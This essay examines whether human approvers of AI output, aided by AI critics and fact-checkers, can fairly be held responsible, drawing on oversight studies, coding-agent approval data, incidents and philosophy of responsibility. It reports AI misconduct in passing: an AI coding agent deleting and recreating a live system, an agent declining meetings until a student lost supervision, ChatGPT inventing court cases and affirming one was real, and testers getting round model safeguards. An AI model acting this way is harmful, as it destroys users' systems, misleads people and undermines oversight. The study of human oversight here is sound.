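The process starts when a model produces something too long or difficult for a person to check unaided, such as a large program. A second model, the critic, lists possible flaws, or two models argue for opposite verdicts. A person reads the result and decides whether the work is good enough. The developer may take her verdict as permission to release the work, and may also train the model on it so that the model learns to produce more of what people approve. This training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

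Before the person decides anything, other people have made choices that limit what she can notice.

| Stage | What somebody has to choose | Who usually chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which of the AI's outputs a person sees at all | Whoever writes the sampling rule |
| Criticism | How many possible flaws to list, and how doubtful they may be | The critic's makers |
| Display | Whether to show evidence, a score or a finished verdict | The designers of the review screen |
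| Judgement | What counts as a flaw, and how long the review may take | The author of the rubric (the scoring guide) and the manager who sets the deadline |
| Use | How much the verdict affects training or release | The developer |

Suppose an AI writes a 3,000-line change to a shop's payment software. An AI reviewer passes it with two minor comments, and an engineer has ten minutes to approve it. She would have to read five lines a second to finish, so she reads the summary, the comments and perhaps 200 lines she picks herself. If the change then charges some customers twice, her name will be on the approval, but the record may not include the fact that the AI reviewer's rubric covered security and style but not billing, or that a manager had promised the feature for that afternoon.

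She is better off than the benefits reviewer, who has only a score and two buttons, because she can see the whole change. She can run tests, ask for the change in smaller pieces or refuse to sign. But whether her ten minutes amount to a real check depends largely on how much the AI reviewer improves her judgement.

### The first AI critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI critics on summaries of short texts. In one example, an AI summarizing the setting of a story about a quiet king described a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. Someone who had skimmed the story could miss this but, once told, could confirm it in seconds, since checking a flaw is usually easier than finding one.

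People who saw such critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in the summaries. They also found the intended flaw 50 percent more often in summaries written to mislead. But most of the flaws they reported came straight from the model, and these alone were about as many as unaided people found in total. People who saw critiques therefore seem to have found fewer flaws by themselves than unaided people did.

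Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at telling flawed answers from good ones than at explaining what was wrong, and larger models didn't clearly close the gap. An AI critic may therefore detect a flaw without conveying it to the reviewer.

OpenAI then built a critic for computer code, called CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

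CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code, most of it quite short. Reviewing 3,000 lines in ten minutes therefore looks hopeless without an AI critic. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

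OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its critique, and in 24 percent of cases they agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they found such a problem in 6 percent. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had already picked out. About three in four of its reports were mistaken or didn't matter much.

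The makers of a critic can adjust this balance. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest score, which included a bonus for each passage the critique commented on. A larger bonus produced critiques that caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist, and the researchers didn't know which setting would help reviewers most. The number of comments the engineer with the payment software sees can depend on a setting like this, which the critic's makers choose.

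### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested how much the display matters. It used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted what it found, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

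The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, and individual crowd workers 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3 percent of the time. Letting people decide just those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 percent. The developer's threshold therefore determined which sentences people saw, so nobody reviewed the mistakes the AI made with confidence above it.

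Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of workers different amounts of the AI's output to help with the doubtful sentences.

| What the workers saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| All of these plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

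Showing evidence without a verdict improved people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose slightly, but that gain could be chance. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with this display and took the majority vote, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3 percent.

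They also tried a short debate, in which the AI wrote one text arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. The debate didn't mislead workers, but they did no better than without help, possibly because they ignored both texts.

The AI and the sentences were the same in every group. People who saw the full argument made mistakes that similar people who didn't see it avoided, so whoever chose what to show them influenced those mistakes more than any single worker did. When a company shows its reviewers a confident verdict and then blames them for agreeing, it is blaming them for an effect it could have measured.

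The best display may also change over time. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, they were right 82.7 percent of the time without help. Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them significantly less accurate.

### Agreeing with the machine's mistakes

A larger follow-up suggests that AI help can remove the corrections that justify having a person there. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including potentially dangerous plans by AI agents and conversations in which an AI might be lying. Each human "committee" had three people, and its answer was the most common one among them.

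Unaided committees were right 62.5 percent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 percent, but they often failed on different items. When Sonnet was wrong, the committee was right in 36.7 percent of cases. With help from Sonnet, which offered up to three possible answers with a reason for each, that figure fell to 20.6 percent. People therefore corrected the model on about 7 of every 100 items instead of about 13. The effect was nearly the same when Gemini helped instead, by splitting the task into smaller questions and answering many of them itself.

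Overall accuracy hardly reflected the additional missed errors. It fell by less than a point with Sonnet's help and rose by two points with Gemini's, because people also agreed more often with the models' correct answers. An employer who looked only at average accuracy could conclude that the Gemini tool had improved its reviewers, although they caught fewer of the model's errors.

Unaided committees recognized 89.7 percent of a set of detailed unsafe plans. With Sonnet's help, they recognized 81.2 percent, so they missed nearly twice as many.

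When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer, its list often included the right one too. The list was in random order, and people couldn't see which answer the model preferred. Even so, on one test about lying, they picked the right answer only 11 percent of the time in such cases. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or people may tend to make the same mistake.

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the differences. On two of the eight question sets, the assistants also had no web search, while the models they were compared with did. But the pattern matches what happened when Jain and colleagues displayed verdicts. Shi and colleagues conclude that help should make errors easier to detect, for example by supplying evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can verify.

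### When nobody knows the right answer

Both studies could count errors because the answers were already known. Much of what AI developers have to judge has no known answer, including which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each topic, four safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would prefer the same proposal 77 percent of the time.

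The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals came from different topics. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with human researchers.

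A manager who relies on one of these models to choose between safety proposals may get fluently argued advice that is little better than chance. She may never find out that the advice was bad, because nobody carries out the rejected proposal to compare. Experts themselves disagree on such choices nearly a quarter of the time, so it would be harsh to blame her for a poor one. It would be fairer to blame whoever told her, without testing the model, that it could judge proposals.

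### Approving a coding agent's commands

Many programmers now approve AI actions throughout the workday. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment, much as the benefits office could by planting errors among its verdicts. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

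Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. About 17 percent refused early in a session, but about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. In the experiment on permission policies described earlier, people stopped about 60 percent of an agent's overreaching actions, but judging those actions was their whole job, while Anthropic's testers were trying to write software.

Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It missed 116, and the testers had refused 6 of those. If a company had required both the check and a human click, the human would have raised the share of commands blocked by about half a percentage point and been on record as approving the other 110.

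The experiment has limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment where no dangerous command could hurt them, and people may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It reports that, among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

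Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts, which suggests that they are still willing to disagree. They see each plan once, in ordinary language, when changing course is easy, whereas the fiftieth request to run a command interrupts them while they are thinking about something else. A developer who wants real human control could ask people fewer questions and ask them earlier.

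Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible because auto mode can fail. But a company that follows this advice should test whether its reviewers catch dangerous commands in such changes before treating their approval as a safeguard.

### Who answers for AI-written code

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review what it did, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays a Financial Times report. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that management had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use.

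Amazon blames "user error", namely misconfigured access controls. It says this could have happened with any tool and that the interruption affected one service in one region. Amazon may be right about the technical cause, but "user error" is at best a partial explanation, because the company pushed its engineers to use the agent and didn't require peer review for access to live systems until afterwards. Amazon didn't name an engineer, so this case is milder than the Uber driver's.

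In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that a senior vice president at Amazon wanted senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon also says that only one of the outages behind the report involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon accepts part of the fault because its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have.

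If an employer introduced such a rule, the senior engineer would know more than the junior one and could probably refuse a change without fear. The rule would be fair to her if she also had enough time to review the code. But if juniors with AI tools produce five times as much code and her other duties stay the same, she will soon have ten minutes to review 3,000 lines.

The developers of Linux, the free operating system, explicitly make a named person responsible for AI-written code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contributor's right to submit code. The human who submits AI-written code must review all of it and take "full responsibility" for it. The rule came with Linux 7.0, after a 2025 meeting at which maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets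 Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Tom's Hardware interprets this responsibility as covering any bugs and security flaws in the code.

For many contributors, this rule doesn't create a moral crumple zone, though it reads as if it does, because they choose whether to use an AI, how much code to submit and when. Someone who can't understand 3,000 lines can submit 300. A contributor whose employer sets the deadline has less choice, but the rule treats both kinds of contributor the same. It also can't guarantee that anyone understands what they sign. In July 2026, when developers were debating how to label AI help, Carlos Maiolino (2026) sent an email quoting a colleague's joke label for a patch written entirely by AI, whose submitter had "no clue" what was in it.

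### Named reviewers and anonymous crowds

A named reviewer who signs off on a release is in much the same position as Cigna's doctors or the officer with the target list. Her name is on the record, while the people who chose the AI critic, the rubric and the deadline are harder to identify.

Outside organizations that test AI models before release also put their names to their findings, though the developer makes the final decision. They can vouch only for what the developer lets them see. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that OpenAI gave this biosecurity group access on October 26, 2026, three weeks before the release. Within four days, SecureBio reported that an early version, with some of its outer safeguards turned off, rarely refused to help evade biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, so SecureBio could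 confirm that its report had led to a change.

The UK's AI Security Institute had less control over GPT-5.5 earlier in the year. Its experts took six hours to find a way around all the safeguards the model had at the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If that version had failed, it would have been unfair to blame the institute for missing the flaw.

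Crowd workers, by contrast, are hard to blame individually. In their first round, Jain and colleagues had 475 people rate sentences, with about five or six people rating each one, and kept only the majority verdict. Shi and colleagues stored identifiers with the ratings but don't publish the ratings, to keep the workers anonymous. If a developer trains a model on such verdicts and the model misleads someone a year later, no journalist will find a worker to name. A single worker's vote also rarely affects the model, because it rarely changes the majority verdict, and that verdict is only one of many thousands.

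Elish's concept therefore doesn't fit these workers. A crumple zone concentrates blame on one person, whereas pooling spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody near the decision seems to have any. The developer is still responsible, because it wrote the rubric, picked the cases and chose what the workers saw, but pooling makes its responsibility easier to overlook.

Pooling verdicts makes them more accurate. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' study, the majority vote was right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individuals. If five people were each right 75 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. The workers' majority fell well short of that because many of them got the same sentences wrong.

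A shared critic can make this worse. If it persuades every worker of the same falsehood, adding workers doesn't help, and the developer gets a unanimous human verdict that merely repeats the critic's. It looks stronger than one engineer's signature but may rest on less independent judgement. Developers could keep the accuracy of pooled verdicts and also name a person who answers for the procedure, including the choice of critic. That would meet the demand for tracing in the debate about weapons without pretending that any crowd worker had control.

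### Does a good critic give the reviewer more control?

Supporters of AI critics can object that a critic gives the human reviewer knowledge, and therefore more control. Without help, the engineer with 3,000 lines has the formal power to stop the release but little idea what she is approving. If a critic points to the line that charges customers twice, she can confirm the bug in two minutes and stop the release. Saunders and colleagues' results support this objection, and so does the evidence display in the DeepMind study.

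When an AI critic finds a flaw, the reviewer becomes more responsible for it. Suppose the critic warns her that a code change would charge a customer twice, shows her a test in which this happens and leaves her time to look. If she approves the change anyway, she can't reasonably complain of being blamed. She is less to blame if the warning was one of forty and most of the others described flaws that didn't exist.

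The objection is weaker for the flaws a critic misses, because a clean report gives people a reason to stop looking. When OpenAI's contractors started with CriticGPT's comments filled in, they often kept or deleted those comments but less often added their own. Shi and colleagues' committees corrected fewer errors when they had help. A manager may also cut review time because the company has bought a critic. The reviewer then knows more about the flaws on the critic's list but has less chance of finding others. The manager who cut her time shares responsibility for what she misses.

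A reviewer's skills may also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends Bainbridge's warning about plant operators to reviewers who only check an AI's output. The DeepMind raters became more accurate between rounds, but they were practicing the task over a fairly short period. *The oversight paradox* recommends regular work without the AI, as pilots practice flying without the autopilot. An employer that wants to hold reviewers responsible in five years would have to pay for those hours.

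### Proofs that a computer can check

Approval is much easier when people can check a result without trusting its maker, as they can in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a Lean proof of the hypothesis.

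Someone who approves such a proof has to check that the statement in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, that the definitions match the ones mathematicians use, and that the file adds no extra assumptions. She doesn't need to read every step or know how the AI found the proof, because the checker rejects false steps, however persuasive the AI is. She, or anyone who doubts her, can run the checker again. If she approves a proof of the wrong statement, it is fair to blame her, because she was able to check the statement herself.

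Most software is tested only on the cases somebody thought to try, but engineers can sometimes state an exact requirement, such as that no order is ever charged twice, and have a computer prove that the code meets it. An engineer with ten minutes to review the code could then spend them on whether the requirement is the right one and what it leaves out. She may well have time to answer both questions. Nobody knows how to write an exact requirement for judging whether a safety proposal is worth funding.

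## Whether an approver can fairly be held responsible

The benefits reviewer can check almost nothing in her twenty seconds, unlike a mathematician who approves a computer-checked proof and can check everything she vouches for. The reviewer arguably doesn't deserve the blame, because she lacked control and knowledge. But if the software's makers and her managers can say the same, nobody is responsible for the claimant's lost income. Two philosophers argued in the 2000s that machines would often create this situation.

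### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The operator is responsible for what the machine does as long as it works as the manual describes, because the manual tells her what to expect and so gives her control. Otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

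Matthias argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms of this kind.

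Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and in a footnote he considers adding an approver. The "trivial solution", he writes, would be to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but anyone who could supply an expert for every machine wouldn't need the machine. Many employers have since used a cheaper approver who lacks the expert's time, knowledge or both.

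In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers can reply that they warned the army of this risk, or that they are no more responsible for a machine that makes its own choices than parents are for their grown children. The commander who sent the aircraft is responsible as long as it resembles artillery, whose shells sometimes miss their targets. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

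Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects armies to drop the requirement because it slows their weapons down. The problem also returns if the human depends on AI for information. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the software marks a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot shoots it down, is the pilot responsible? The same question applies to an officer working through Lavender's list.

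An army could declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow objects that this risks punishing people for things they couldn't control. A moral crumple zone creates the same risk without any declaration, usually for someone of lower rank. Once the victims and the press know the approver's name, they have less reason to keep asking who else was responsible.

### Doubts about the gap

Matthias and Sparrow both focus on the moment when the machine does something unexpected. Matthias sets statistics aside, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee against a mistake. But someone who installs a system knowing that it fails 3 percent of the time imposes that risk on everyone who depends on it, even if she can't tell whom it will hurt. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such elevators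 without advertising the dangers.

Many AI systems also don't keep learning once they are in use. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) point out in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that a deployed agent's weights, the numbers set during training, are fixed. Before relying on such a system, an organization can therefore measure how often it fails, although it may still not know why.

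In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. People already respond to harm by demanding an explanation, asking for repair or insisting that somebody change, among other ways, and some of these responses don't require the person to have controlled the outcome. He is also open to directing some of them at machines. That seems less promising because, as Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue, practices such as progressive discipline presuppose a continuous person who develops through experience. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be so bad. He doubts that they would have terrible consequences or make a war unjust.

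For most of the approvers described so far, the sceptics are right that somebody is responsible. Somebody at Cigna designed the batches, and somebody in the Israeli army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists unread. But the ordinary ways of assigning responsibility don't reliably identify these people, and they also produced the headlines about the pilots of Flight 447 and the charge against only the Uber driver. In such cases the crumple zone draws attention away from people who were already responsible, rather than filling a gap in responsibility.

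A real responsibility gap can still occur if a hospital tests its software thoroughly and gives its doctors plenty of time, but a fault that nobody could have foreseen harms a patient. Matthias offers a good model for such cases, in which a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole. People don't look for a culprit, and society bears the cost. The patient likewise deserves compensation, and the doctor who approved the result should not be blamed.

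John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that people should sometimes welcome a gap. Some decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. Handing such a decision to a machine may spare people the moral burden of making it. But this works only if nobody has to approve the machine's choice, because a nurse who must click "confirm" carries the burden without having made the decision. Danaher's argument also doesn't cover the benefits reviewer's mistake. That decision wasn't tragic, because the claimant was innocent and a proper look at the file might have shown it.

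### Tracing fault to the decision to take the job

People who want to hold the approver responsible can point to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is to blame because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, a reviewer may be unable to check the AI's verdict properly, but she chose to take the job. Philosophers call this argument tracing, which is different from the tracing condition in the debate about weapons.

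The argument works only if the person made the earlier choice freely and could reasonably have foreseen where it might lead. Manuel Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), objects that people often couldn't have foreseen it. Someone who applies for a job reviewing benefit decisions doesn't expect to have twenty seconds for each. But she finds out in her first week, and she chooses to go back every day after that. After six months, she knows she is signing for files she hasn't read.

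She may also need the salary. She still has a choice, but that need limits what others can fairly demand of her. The drunk driver only had to give up a few drinks or pay for a taxi. How much anyone should sacrifice depends on what is at stake for other people. Quitting over unpaid $350 blood tests is a lot to ask of a doctor with a family to support, but an officer who approves bombings can't excuse himself by pointing to his career.

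If she quits and her replacement signs the same verdicts, her resignation changes nothing for the claimant. If blame depends on how much an alternative would have helped, as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she then bears very little blame for his lost income. But she rarely knows for certain what a replacement would do, and an office that keeps losing reviewers may have to raise the time allowance. She also certified a review that hadn't taken place, and the excuse doesn't cover that. Without resigning, she could have complained in writing or spent longer on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. If she tried nothing like this for six months, that counts against her.

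Tracing therefore supports blaming her for going along with a sham, which is a much smaller fault than causing the claimant's loss. Everyone in her office who signs unread files is equally at fault, including those whose verdicts all happened to be right, but the public blames only the one whose case reached a journalist. The argument also applies to her manager, who took a better-paid job with the power to set the quota and could foresee the errors more easily than she could.

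### Taking responsibility for what one did not control

Some philosophers suggest that a person can become responsible by agreeing to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, replying to Sparrow in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A general who does this has a strong reason to find out how the weapon behaves, and can refuse to deploy it if the findings are unsatisfactory.

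A junior approver who signs a statement of "full responsibility" has neither of these advantages. Her employer wrote the statement, and she would lose her job if she refused to sign it. Even the general doesn't become guilty of a massacre by agreeing to take the punishment for it, so Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment remains. Agreement works better for duties such as explaining what happened or paying compensation, which people can take on without being at fault.

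Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, base their account on the duty to explain. In their example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of messages an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose. Instead, she tells it beforehand what matters and when to consult her, then reads its records and corrects her instructions. Over a week, the agent declines so many meetings that it cuts a student off from supervision.

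She approved none of those refusals, but Baum and colleagues hold that she owes the student an answer whether or not she was at fault. They call this strict moral answerability. Her answer may show that the instructions were sound, or that she couldn't reasonably have noticed what was missing from them. She can be blamed only if she can show neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues, following earlier work by Kiener, reply that an approver had this opportunity beforehand, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. This reply is persuasive for someone who writes the instructions and decides how often to check the records. But at the benefits office, whoever chose the software and set the quota had that opportunity. The reviewer can be asked what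 she did in her twenty seconds, but her superiors owe the claimant a fuller answer.

Baum and colleagues argue that holding one person more responsible doesn't make others less so. The researcher and the company that built her agent can both be fully answerable to the student. On this view, an office can't reduce its own responsibility by pointing out that the reviewer also signed. The account covers only cases with a single person in charge, though, and doesn't settle who must pay compensation. Baum and colleagues also admit that written instructions and inspection records can end up existing only for show.

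### Does accountability make people check?

A more practical argument is that people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for mistakes. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested this with students in a simplified flying task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid told them when something needed a response.

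In an experiment by Skitka, described in the NASA report *Automation*, 80 students worked without any special accountability, half of them with an automated aid. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges never were, but on average they followed 3.92 of the six instructions that the other instruments contradicted. Only one student followed none. Students with the aid also missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. Even so, the aid improved overall performance from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89.

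Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then varied accountability in a similar simulation, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students in advance that they would have to justify their performance, and made different groups answer for different aspects of it. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions followed less of the aid's wrong advice and missed fewer of the events it hadn't announced. The effect of accountability evidently depends on what people have to answer for, and Cigna's monthly scorecards made doctors answer for speed.

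Other tests have had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots of highly automated aircraft, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the study had imposed it, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

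Nobody knows how long the effect found in the student experiments lasts. Those experiments also had an authority figure present, as Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with a computer partner. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, but not on how ready they felt to justify their decisions. This is weak evidence, partly because telling people that their results don't count may do more than remove accountability.

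In Skitka's simulation, participants could catch the aid's mistakes by glancing at information on the same screen. Extra motivation doesn't help a reviewer who can't see the evidence. If she expects blame for errors she can't detect, she may start rejecting verdicts at random or sending every awkward case to a colleague. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that short deadlines and productivity targets make it rational to accept verdicts routinely. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of people's overreliance on AI to the incentives in their task, and reports that changing those incentives reduced overreliance significantly.

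The students in these experiments expected only to explain themselves, so an employer can get the same benefit without blaming reviewers for errors they could not have prevented. The employer can discuss a sample of decisions with each reviewer, provided the reviewer had time to make them properly.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had made up. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT, which supplied court decisions that didn't exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that federal court.

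LoDuca was an approver. He signed work that a colleague had prepared with AI, and he hadn't read the cases it cited. Under the federal rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that he has made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". The judge, P. Kevin Castel, wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. They had made things much worse by standing by the cases after the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find them.

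Blaming LoDuca seems fair. Looking up a case by name takes a few minutes, he had the authority to hold back the filing, and no quota forced him to sign. The check also didn't require him to understand how ChatGPT works or to compete with it at legal reasoning. He only had to find out whether the cases existed. (The firm's research subscription had poor coverage of federal cases, which made the search somewhat harder. That is a reason for the firm to share the fine, as it did.)

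The example is less useful for errors that take longer to find. An AI can cite a real case but misstate what the court decided, and the lawyer has to read the whole decision to catch the error. If her firm gives her an hour to check forty decisions, her position is closer to the benefits reviewer's than to LoDuca's, although her name is on the filing too.

### Four ways to place liability

Courts and lawmakers have to decide who pays as well as who is to blame, because even a correct finding of blame doesn't replace the claimant's income. The decision about who pays also affects how much care people take before anything goes wrong.

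| Rule | Who pays | What it encourages | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deploying organization is liable | The benefits office, insurer or hospital | Giving approvers enough time, or not using the tool | The organization treats payouts as a running cost, or punishes the approver internally |
| The maker is strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault | The developer, and its customers through higher prices | Safer products and better testing | The customer keeps the savings from rushed reviews while the maker pays for the errors |
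| Negligence, with a test of whether review was feasible | Whoever skipped an affordable precaution | Designing reviews that people can actually perform | The victim gets nothing if nobody was careless |
| Approvers who record that they couldn't check are protected | Nobody under this rule alone, so it needs one of the others | Honest records of nominal review | The record becomes one more box to tick |

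Employers in many countries must pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. But a reviewer who did everything possible in twenty seconds may not have been negligent, in which case the employer would not be liable under this rule. It is better to hold the organization liable for its own choices, as the Paris court did with Air France's training. Organizations can't easily shift responsibility for those choices to a machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong information about fares.

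A new European Union directive extends strict product liability to software, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. When a product is so complex that people can't work out how it harmed them, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if they show that it is likely. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so a claimant who lost only her benefits would have to rely on other law.

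Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues against strict liability for a different reason. He fears it would act as a tax on innovation and could stifle open-source development, since developers would pay for misuse by strangers. He prefers a negligence standard based on a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

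Suppose 5 percent of the benefits office's fraud verdicts are wrong, reading the file would reveal four out of five errors, and each wrongful penalty costs a claimant $4,000. Reading a file then lowers the chance of a wrongful penalty by 4 percentage points, which saves claimants an average of $160. If reading it takes ten minutes and the employee earns $36 an hour, the office's burden is $6. The office is therefore clearly negligent if it doesn't allow the ten minutes. The reviewer's burden is much heavier, because she could lose her job for taking them.

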